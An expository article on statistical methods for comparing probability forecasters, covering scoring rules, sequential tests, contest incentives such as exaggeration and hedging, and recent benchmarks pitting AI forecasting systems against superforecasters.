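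Under the likelihood test, chance alone decides whether D or W wins. On half of the days they agree, and the ratio of their products stays the same. On the other days one says 70%, the other says 30%, and the true chance is 50%, so the ratio moves by a factor of 7/3 in either direction with equal probability. A forecaster who gets four such days ahead leads by 30 to 1, so an organiser who stops the contest at 20 to 1 will announce a winner after 32 days on average. F needs about as long to beat D by the same margin, so the time taken doesn't show whether a win was due to chance. Ville's inequality does not help, because it protects only a forecaster whose probability is still correct after hearing the rival's. The derivative test never gives a verdict on D and W, because the ratio keeps rising and falling.

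### A better forecast from the same table

The organiser can use the profile table to forecast 90% when both contestants say 70%, 10% when both say 30%, and 50% when they disagree. These are F's forecasts, although neither D nor W could have made them alone.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| D or W alone | 0.21 |
| Average of D and W | 0.19 |
| Frequency from the profile table, or F | 0.17 |

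The average is better than either forecaster, but it is too cautious when they agree. That caution would be right if both had read the same barometer, since two forecasts of 70% would still mean a 70% chance. The organiser needs the outcomes to find out whether the forecasters have separate information or the same information. After 100 days, each profile contains about 25 days, and its observed frequency has a standard error of six to ten percentage points. Four times as many days would halve the standard error.

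### Being right given what everyone knows

Feinberg and Stewart's informed forecaster knows the true chance, whereas Strähl and Ziegel use a standard that depends only on what the contestants know. Each forecaster has an information set, which contains the past outcomes that everyone can see and anything that forecaster learns from other sources. A forecaster is *ideal* if their forecast is the correct probability given their own information, and *cross-ideal* if it is the correct probability given all the forecasters' information combined.

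D and W are both ideal, but only F is cross-ideal. By this standard, the best forecaster is one whose forecasts can't be improved with information from its rivals. If humidity moved the chance of rain by another five points and nobody measured it, F would still be cross-ideal, even though it would no longer know the true chance.

Cross-calibration uses only the forecasts, which may reveal less than the forecasters know. Suppose S knows whether the two clues point the same way, but not which way. If they do, the chance of rain is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and if they don't, it is 50%. S therefore says 50% every day. D passes against S, because it rains on 70% of D's 70% days. But if D and S shared what they know, they could work out the true chance every day.

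*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a related distinction between the value of an AI system's information by itself and its marginal value to a person who already knows something. In the rain example, S's knowledge has no value by itself, but it would improve D's Brier score by 0.04. The barometer reading would improve the score of someone who knows nothing by 0.04, but it wouldn't improve D's. An AI system can therefore become more accurate without becoming more useful to an expert if it improves only on matters the expert already understands.

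A forecaster can also fail cross-calibration without lacking any information. Strähl and Ziegel simulate an "unfocused" forecaster, who knows the true distribution but each time blends it with a copy shifted up or down at random. With 50 observations, one of their tests detected the miscalibration in only 17% of simulations. When they added a perfect forecaster's predictions to the test, it rejected the unfocused forecaster in 64%. Someone who ran both tests might easily conclude that the forecaster was well calibrated and merely lacked the rival's information. Strähl and Ziegel advise running the same tests on the rival before drawing conclusions.

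Strähl and Ziegel also tested two real forecasters, the Bank of England and a simple formula that predicts inflation from past inflation. The tests rejected both on 45 quarterly forecasts of consumer price inflation between 2004 and 2015. The formula seemed to give better estimates of the chance of low inflation, so they suggest using it to adjust that part of the Bank's forecasts.

### Correcting two models that disagree

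A profile table needs enough days in every profile. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, pool the profiles in which the forecasts differ in the same direction. Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models that give a probability for each case, such as a day or a patient, and a set of past cases not used to build either model. Unlike the tests in the previous sections, it assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population.

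The user chooses a gap ε and a share α. As long as the models differ by more than ε on at least a share α of the cases, the procedure does the following:

1. It sorts those cases into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability. At least one group contains α/2 or more of all cases.
2. In that group the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε. The actual frequency must therefore be at least ε/2 away from one of the averages, so the data show that at least one model is wrong about the group.
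3. It shifts that model's forecasts for the whole group so that their average matches the frequency. This lowers the model's Brier score by the group's share of cases times the square of the error, which is at least α/2 × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

If both groups or both models qualify, Reconcile makes the correction that lowers a Brier score the most. It also rounds the corrections, which can cost up to half of the improvement and leaves at least αε²/16 per round. Since a Brier score cannot fall below zero, two models with initial scores B₁ and B₂ need at most

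(B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²)

rounds. Two people who accept the same data therefore cannot go on defending models that often disagree, unless they refuse to correct errors that the data reveal.

Suppose we apply Reconcile to D and W, with ε at ten percentage points and α at 5%. On the days when D says 70% and W says 30%, it rains half of the time, so both are off by 20 points. Reconcile changes both forecasts to 50%, and does the same on the days when D says 30% and W says 70%. D and W then agree every day, after four corrections, compared with an upper bound of 13,440 rounds. Each correction lowers one of the Brier scores by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so both end at 0.19.

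D and W now agree, but it still rains on 90% of the days when both say 70%. Reconcile changes forecasts only where the models disagree, so here it stops at the simple average. Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees that the models agree, not that they are right. They mention an alternative called Merge, which corrects each profile separately and would produce F's forecasts here. Neither procedure always needs less data. If we ignore logarithmic factors, halving ε multiplies the number of cases needed by 4 for Reconcile and by 16 for Merge, while halving α multiplies it by 8 for Reconcile and by 2 for Merge.

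Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, credit risk and reoffending. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points on at least 5% of cases. Reconcile finished within seven rounds every time, although the upper bound ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. The disagreement on new cases nearly always fell to zero.

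They also proved that the weaker model's final Brier score is at most 4ε + 3α above the stronger model's original score. With their settings this margin is 0.95, which guarantees almost nothing, since a Brier score cannot exceed 1. In experiments, they combined several models by applying Reconcile to one pair after another, and the result remained useful even after they replaced most of the models with random guessers. The order of the pairs did affect the result, and on one set of income data, two different orders gave final scores of 0.146 and 0.155. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) handles many models by repeatedly correcting the pairs that disagree most.

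Roth and colleagues suggest spending more time and effort on the few cases where two models still disagree, perhaps by asking a panel of experts. This is worthwhile only if the experts know something the models don't.

### Testing whether a person adds to an algorithm

Comparing accuracy does not answer that question. Suppose an algorithm uses only the barometer and gives D's forecasts, while a person watches the wind but is overconfident and puts the chance of rain at either 95% or 5%. The person's Brier score is 0.27, which is worse than the algorithm's 0.21 and worse than the score for always saying 50%. But anyone who knew both forecasts could work out the true chance of rain every day.

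Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test whether the person's forecasts still help to predict the outcome once we know everything the algorithm uses. Their method, ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Pair up cases in which the algorithm's inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two forecasts.
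3. Calculate the person's total error on the altered record, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
4. Count how often an altered record does as well as the real one. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the person knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping their forecasts between cases with the same inputs should make no difference on average. In the rain example, we would pair days with the same barometer reading. A pair is informative only if the person gave the two days different forecasts and it rained on just one of them. The person gave the wet day the higher forecast in nine out of ten such pairs, whereas someone who knew only the barometer reading would do so in five. The count depends only on which forecast was higher, so overconfidence does not affect it.

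Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that adds up points for nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to hospitalise a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned within 30 days after being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one.

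| Who goes to hospital | Share hospitalised | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were hospitalised | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Hospitalising everyone with a score above 2 would have led to more correct decisions than the doctors made, while missing very few of the patients in danger. Based on these figures, a hospital might consider admitting patients by score alone.

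ExpertTest nevertheless found that the doctors used information missing from the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. If the doctors had no extra information, a split this favourable to them would occur less than once in ten billion times. The doctors may have learned from talking to patients, for example, that some took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not included in the score.

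The result does not show how much the doctors' knowledge is worth. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors made the same decision for both. An algorithm that used more information might also catch up with the doctors. Hospitalising patients also makes it easier to give them urgent treatment, and since that treatment counts as an adverse outcome, it makes the decision to hospitalise look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a specialist usually decides on the treatment and they counted patients who returned after being sent home.

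ExpertTest can also compare a person with a particular algorithm by pairing cases in which the algorithm gave the same forecast. Like the profile table, this tests whether one forecaster's predictions matter when the other's stay the same. Pairing works less well when the algorithm uses many inputs, because few cases are then similar in every respect.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use the expert's extra information to improve the forecasts. They group the cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can tell apart, then fit a line in each group to predict the outcome from the expert's forecast. When the barometer is low, this would turn the overconfident person's 95% into 90% and their 5% into 50%. In an experiment on diagnosing a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, the algorithms were at least as accurate as the doctors on average, but the doctors'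 judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

### Comparing decisions instead of forecasts

In Babichenko's contests between a decision maker and an adviser, both sides care only about winning, and the public sees only the result of the decision maker's choice. If the two sides choose at the same time, a scoring rule identifies the better informed one. When they pick the same option, the decision maker gains points equal to the benefit it produces. When they pick different options, the decision maker loses points equal to the benefit of its own choice divided by one less than the number of options. The decision maker wins if its long-run average score is zero or more, and otherwise the adviser wins.

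Suppose that in each round, one of two options is worth 9 and the other 1. A decision maker who knows which is which can choose the better option only one time in ten. If the adviser recommends the better option, the decision maker's expected score is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If the adviser recommends the worse one, the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The adviser cannot push the average below zero, so the decision maker wins.

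When only the adviser knows which option is better, the decision maker doesn't know which one to choose rarely. If the decision maker picks at random, the adviser can recommend the worse option every time, and the decision maker loses an average of 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4 points per round. No other way of choosing would reduce this loss.

The rule therefore identifies the better informed side, but an informed decision maker who plays to win produces an average benefit of only 1.8 per round, when 9 was available. Other such rules can do better, but with two options none can guarantee more than half of the attainable benefit. Decision makers can reveal their knowledge through choices alone only if they randomise differently depending on which option is better. Babichenko shows that this requires them to randomise all the time, and so they sometimes choose the worse option on purpose.

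This limit applies to rules that score every round the same way. A tester could instead compare the two sides only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward the decision maker for good results in all the others. In the long run, this achieves the full benefit and identifies the better informed side with a probability as close to 100% as the tester likes. But a contest of 100 rounds would compare the two sides in only ten of them.

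An example shows why identification can fail when one side sees the other's choice before responding. Suppose the decision maker moves first and chooses between a safe option worth 2 and a risky project that is equally likely to pay 1 or 3. The decision maker has a signal about the project that is right 75% of the time, and makes the best choice given that signal. Consider two possible advisers:

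- an ignorant adviser, who has no information of their own; and
- an expert adviser, who also sees the signal and, whenever it is unfavourable, knows exactly what the project would pay.

With either adviser, the public sees the project go ahead half the time and pay 3 in three quarters of those cases. The expert's extra knowledge is only about projects the decision maker rejects, and nobody sees what those would have paid. The ignorant adviser can therefore invent recommendations that look just like the expert's. Babichenko uses this example to show that when the decision maker moves first, no test can both identify the better informed adviser and encourage the best decisions.

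When the adviser speaks first, the scoring rule that works for such choices compares the project's result with the safe option's value. It penalises the adviser for bad advice only if the project goes ahead. A better informed decision maker may therefore have to accept a project they expect to fail in order to expose a bad recommendation.

Babichenko suggests asking both sides to forecast the result of the option the decision maker chooses, and comparing their average squared errors. This reveals extra knowledge about the chosen options, but it would not help the expert adviser in the example. Both sides would forecast 2 for the safe option and 2.5 for the projects that go ahead, so they would tie. If the two sides instead took turns as decision maker, the expert would accept the good projects that the other side rejects, and would average a benefit of 2.375 per round, compared with the other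 side's 2.25.

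## How many questions a contest needs, and how contestants game a short one

A real contest ends with a finite list of resolved questions. The organiser usually scores every forecast, adds up the scores and gives the prize to whoever has the best total. When the list is short, luck can easily put the worse forecaster ahead. Contestants who know this can also improve their chances of winning by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

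### How much of a lead is luck

Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and A says 70% each time while a rival says 60%. A's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens (0.09 against 0.16) and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't (0.49 against 0.36). A's average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation of the gain is about 0.092, or about nine times the average gain.

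Over n independent questions, the average gain has a standard error of 0.092/√n. The expected gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340. More generally, if A gives the true chance p and the rival is off by d, the number of questions needed for a gap of two standard errors is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

Detecting the gap takes only 84 questions if the rival is off by 20 points, but more than 1,300 if the rival is off by five. Even these counts are too low, because the observed gap will be smaller than the expected one half of the time. To have an 80% chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors between the 70% and 60% forecasters, a contest needs about 680 questions.

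With 20 questions, the rival finishes ahead of A in 23% of contests and ties in 16%. With 100 questions, A finishes ahead in 84%.

### Related questions and unequal questions

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about inflation in ten neighbouring countries may all depend on the price of oil. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) warns that a good record on many variables in one period may come from a single lucky judgement about something that affects them all. In the extreme case, every question is a copy of the first, so further questions add no information. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to prove that no contest rule can reliably find the best forecaster for every possible set of events, however many questions there are.

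If the questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation r, then n questions are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 340 questions are worth only about 92. An organiser can allow for the correlation by adding up the score differences within each group and calculating the standard error from the group totals.

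Contestants also need to answer the same questions. The best possible expected Brier score is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. Someone who answers only questions about the 95% events and says 85% each time expects a score of 0.0575, far better than a perfect forecaster who answers only questions about the 50% events.

If contestants choose their own questions, the organiser can compare any two contestants on the questions they both answered. The organiser can also subtract a benchmark's score from each contestant's score on the same question. Qu and colleagues use the average forecast as their benchmark. This adjustment is fair only if the benchmark is about equally good on every question, and the average forecast is easier to beat on a question that attracts only weak contestants.

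### Testing for equal accuracy

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that both forecasters have the same expected score. The tester averages the score differences and divides the average by its standard error, which should allow for correlation between successive questions. A result above about 2 or below about -2 is evidence against equal accuracy at the 5% level.

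The test relies on the score differences behaving stably over time and on the tester fixing the number of questions in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a similar test at the 5% level on two equally good forecasters over 600 events. When the tester also checked the results after 150, 300 and 450 events, and stopped at the first significant result, the false positive rate rose to 12%.

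Their own method uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The tester multiplies the e-values from successive questions, checks the product after each one, and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis this way is at most 5%, however many questions are asked. The likelihood ratio in A's favour is such a product when the null hypothesis is that the rival's forecasts are the true probabilities.

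But a forecaster can be wrong and still be better than a rival. If A forecasts 70% and the rival forecasts 60%, the rival has a better expected Brier score whenever the true chance is below 65%, the midpoint. To test whether the rival is at least as good as A, Henzi and Ziegel therefore replace the rival's forecast with the midpoint. The product is multiplied by 70/65 when the event happens and by 30/35 when it does not. The average multiplier is 1 if the true chance is 65%, and below 1 if the true chance is lower.

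When the true chance is 70%, Henzi and Ziegel's product takes about 530 questions on average to reach 20, while the likelihood ratio takes about 140. But reaching 20 with the product supports a different conclusion. Suppose the true chance is 64%, so the rival is wrong but closer to the truth than A. In a contest with no closing date, A's likelihood ratio still reaches 20 to 1 at some point about half the time, while the product reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

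### Better on some questions or better on average

When forecasts vary from question to question, Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that the rival was at least as good as A on *every* question. Rejecting it shows only that A was better on some questions. A could be slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days, to use an example from Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas's *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*.

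Choe and Ramdas test a weaker null hypothesis, that the rival has been at least as good on average up to every point in the contest. They also give a confidence sequence, a range for the average difference in expected scores that is valid at all times at once. In its simplest form, the range extends on either side of the observed average by

√((v + ρ) ln((v + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n,

where α is the permitted error rate, v is the sum of the squared gaps between the two forecasts so far, and ρ is a positive constant fixed in advance. For the 70% and 60% forecasters, with α at 5% and ρ at 1, this margin shrinks to 0.01 after about 920 questions. That is nearly three times the 340 needed when the tester looks only once. Their main method also uses the observed variance, and the range is often much narrower.

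| Test | Null hypothesis | When the tester may look |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Mariano | Both have the same expected score | Once, after a number of questions fixed in advance |
| Likelihood ratio | The rival's forecasts are the true probabilities | Any time |
| Henzi and Ziegel | The rival is at least as good on every question | Any time |
| *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* | The rival is at least as good on average so far, at every point | Any time |

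The choice of test can change the conclusion on real data. Both papers compared methods for turning the output of weather models into a chance of rain at four European airports. For one-day forecasts at Frankfurt, a general-purpose method had a Brier score of 0.109, and a simplified version of a method designed for rainfall had 0.114. The Diebold-Mariano test favoured the general method, with a one-sided p-value of 0.02, and Henzi and Ziegel's product passed 100. Choe and Ramdas found too little evidence that the general method was better on average, even with about 1,800 forecasts.

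In a larger dataset, the 25,165 Major League Baseball games played from 2010 to 2019, probabilities derived from betting odds had a better average Brier score than those of the website FiveThirtyEight. The advantage was between 0.0006 and 0.0027, with 95% confidence. That range stayed above zero only after about 10,000 games.

An organiser who compares many contestants is likely to find some differences that are due to chance. Among 1,000 comparisons of equally good forecasters, about 50 will look significant at the 5% level. Qu and colleagues studied hundreds of economists who forecast 14 American economic variables for Bloomberg. Some economists seemed to beat the simple average of their peers when tested individually. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no meaningful evidence that any did, although many beat a formula based on past values.

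*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends Choe and Ramdas's approach to several forecasters at once, with case studies on Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts. A model confidence set contains the forecasters that could still be the best, given the data so far. Remaining in the set is only weak evidence that a forecaster is good, since the others may simply have been worse.

### When the Brier and log scores disagree

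If one of two forecasters gives the true probabilities, every proper score favours that forecaster on average. When both are wrong, the ranking may depend on the score. Suppose that eight out of 100 unlikely events happen. One forecaster said 1% every time and another said 20%:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.079 | 0.378 |
| Always 20% | 0.088 | 0.334 |

The 1% forecaster wins on the Brier score because 1% is closer than 20% to the actual frequency of 8%. The 20% forecaster wins on the log score, which penalizes the 1% forecaster 4.6 points for each of the eight events that happened.

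Henzi and Ziegel's formulas give the event frequency at which the lead changes from one forecaster to the other under each score. The 1% forecaster gets the better Brier score if fewer than 10.5% of the events happen, but gets the better log score only if fewer than 6.6% happen. Between these two frequencies, the 1% forecaster wins on the Brier score and loses on the log score.

Other proper scores have their own switching points. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a 70% chance, which one forecaster puts at 90% and another at 51%. The Brier score favours 51%, while another proper score, the spherical score, favours 90%.

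The organiser should therefore choose the score before seeing any results, and base the choice on what the forecasts are for. The log score suits a user who would suffer badly from treating a rare disaster as almost impossible.

### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

Proper scores reward honesty only if contestants want the best expected score. Someone competing for a single prize wants the best chance of finishing first, which may mean reporting a forecast they don't believe.

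Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. An honest forecaster says 90%, and a rival who believes the same says 100%. The rival has the better Brier score whenever the event happens, and so wins 90% of the time. On ten such independent events, the rival wins only if all ten happen, because the rival loses more on one failure than they gain on nine successes. The probability of ten successes is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

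In general, the rival finishes ahead if fewer than 5% of the events fail to happen:

| Number of events | Chance that the rival finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 2% |

Switching to the log score doesn't help with ten events. The rival gets an infinite penalty if any event fails to happen, but someone who cares only about first place is no worse off finishing infinitely far behind than narrowly behind. The organiser could instead withhold the verdict until the likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1. Even if all ten events happen, the ratio favours the rival by only 2.9 to 1, so the organiser would not yet declare a winner.

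Exaggerating helps a forecaster even more when others exaggerate too. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a 50% chance. Alice correctly says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice cannot win. If she said 0% or 100% instead, she would win half of the time.

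Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict the American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modelled both the games and the forecasts other contestants were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

### Why a leader may hedge

Forecasters who expect to win have the opposite incentive. They can protect their lead by moving their forecasts towards those of their rivals, which lowers their expected score but also makes it less variable.

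In the rain example, if A honestly forecasts 90% or 10% each day, A beats B's constant 50% outright over ten days as long as the less likely outcome happens at most twice, which has a probability of 93%. If A says 70% and 30% instead, A still wins when it happens three times, and the probability of winning rises to 99%.

A longer contest does not remove this incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a contest of exactly this form, with one informed forecaster and any number of others who report close to 50%. They prove that with 32 or more events, moving 20 points towards 50% gives A a better chance of winning than any set of forecasts within about four points of the truth. But the advantage soon becomes tiny, because after 100 days an honest A fails to beat B less than once in a million contests.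 Hedging therefore matters more to people who want to use A's forecasts than to an organiser who only wants to find the best forecaster.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be nearly honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently uncertain about each other's forecasts. Roughly, each must expect to win between 20% and 80% of the time. With several strong contestants the incentive to exaggerate returns, because each has to beat the best score among the others. Organizers could reveal less on the leaderboard, since contestants misreport most when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

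### Choosing the winner by lottery

Paying every contestant according to a proper score would make honest forecasting their best strategy, but organisers usually prefer to award one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, the contest cannot always give contestants a strict incentive to be honest. There are finitely many possible results but infinitely many forecasts, so some changes to a forecast won't affect a contestant's chance of winning.

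They therefore propose a lottery called ELF. Let a contestant's score be 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With n contestants and one event, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances always add up to 1. Contestants cannot change each other's scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which requires an honest forecast. Between A and B, A wins with probability ½ + ½ × (0.91 − 0.75) = 58%.

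For several events, ELF averages these chances, so A's probability of winning stays at 58% however many events there are. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Its probability of choosing the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows. It rewards honesty as long as contestants believe the events are independent. Witkowski and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, no such lottery can favour contestants in the order of their expected log scores, because the log score has no limit.

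Frongillo and colleagues reduce the randomness by accepting forecasts that are only nearly honest. In their lottery, called multiplicative weights, each contestant's chance is proportional to e^(η × total score). When η is small, no single event affects the chances much, so a contestant gains almost nothing from gambling on one. If a forecast is more than 4η from the contestant's belief, some other forecast is better whatever the other contestants do. If η is 0.025, for example, contestants have no reason to misreport by more than ten percentage points.

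These are A's chances of beating B under each rule, if both report honestly and a coin toss breaks ties:

| Rule | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | 96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| ELF | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| I-ELF | 69% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.025 | 51% | 60% | 98% |

Large fields make the lotteries less reliable. In I-ELF, even a perfect forecaster among 1,000 contestants wins each event's lottery at most 0.2% of the time, so a lucky novice can easily collect more wins. Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many independent events are enough for each rule. The next table applies their formulas to a contest that should have a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best:

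| Contestants | Highest score, if all are honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 440,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 million | 210,000 |

These bounds cover the worst case, and many contests would need far fewer events. But a tolerance of 0.1 is too loose to distinguish the 70% forecaster from the 60% forecaster. That requires a tolerance below 0.01, which multiplies every figure by at least 100.

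For the 2017 Kaggle contest, Frongillo and colleagues count 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 events, one for each possible pairing of the 68 teams. A knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games, so most of the forecasts were for games that were never played.

### Scoring contestants against their best peers

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind of lottery. They attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of choosing winners at random. Their alternative, WOMAC, reduces the effect of luck by comparing each forecast with an estimate of the event's true chance instead of with the outcome. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 6% to an event with a 5% chance gets a terrible score if it happens, despite being nearly right.

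To score a contestant on a question, the organiser finds the other contestants with the best Brier scores on the remaining questions and uses the average of their forecasts on this question as the estimate. The contestant's score is the squared difference between their own forecast and that estimate. The contestant with the lowest total score wins.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove two results about the idea behind this method. The first is that, under certain assumptions about what contestants know, honesty would be an equilibrium if the organiser could score contestants against the true values. That means no contestant could gain by misreporting while the others were honest. They do not prove that contestants will be honest under WOMAC itself. The second result is that the best forecaster wins more often when the estimate is more precise.

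They tested the method on two past tournaments, one with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters and the other with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. They repeatedly scored the forecasters on 5 to 40 questions, then checked their Brier scores on ten other questions. In both tournaments, WOMAC scores predicted performance on those ten questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. The forecasters had not competed under WOMAC, so the experiment could not show how the rule would change their behaviour.

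WOMAC also depends on having several good forecasters. In a contest between A and B alone, the rule would score each against the other, and they would always tie. Suppose A faces 40 copies of B, and the estimate is the average of the best two peers. A's best peers are two Bs, who say 50%, so A's score is 0.4² = 0.16 per day. Each B's best peers are A and another B, whose forecasts average 70% or 30%, so each B scores only 0.2² = 0.04, and A finishes last even though it is the only contestant who knows the chance of rain.

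## AI forecasters against human forecasters

In late 2026 the best AI systems and the best human forecasters score about the same. The two main contests between them have too few questions to show which side is ahead. Human forecasters led both contests as recently as 2025.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites where a crowd has already given the event a probability. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered one set of questions. The median of their forecasts is the human benchmark.

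In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these systems, Cassi's, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts.

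The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, though one may still exist.

Today's systems and the superforecasters have never answered the same questions. To compare them on market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculated the results from the published data. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score, on newer questions, was −0.022. The difference is 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.012 if we treat the two scores as independent.

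ForecastBench publishes an index instead of these adjusted scores:

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. C changes as new questions resolve, so a forecaster's index can change without a single new forecast. These are the figures for market questions from Dominus and from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026):

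| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' adjusted score was the same on both dates, but their index fell by almost five points because the market did worse on the questions that had resolved since April. The best AI system gained less than a point on the index, but it went from slightly behind the market to well ahead of it.

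Using the market to compare forecasters assumes that it was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024, but AI traders may have made it harder. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, where similar AIs have since begun to compete with it. If such trading has made prices more accurate, the same lead over the market takes more skill now than it did in 2024.

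Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the human benchmark. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which tend to beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled a new human round for autumn 2026.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

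The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest much closer to the one in the theorems, because bots and humans answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament of early 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions.

Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions. Had it picked them by their results on the 99 shared questions, some would have made the team through luck on those very questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two. If the bots gave the outcome probability b and the professionals gave it p, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

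100 × ln(b/p).

This is 100 times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bot team's average scores so far are:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
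| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

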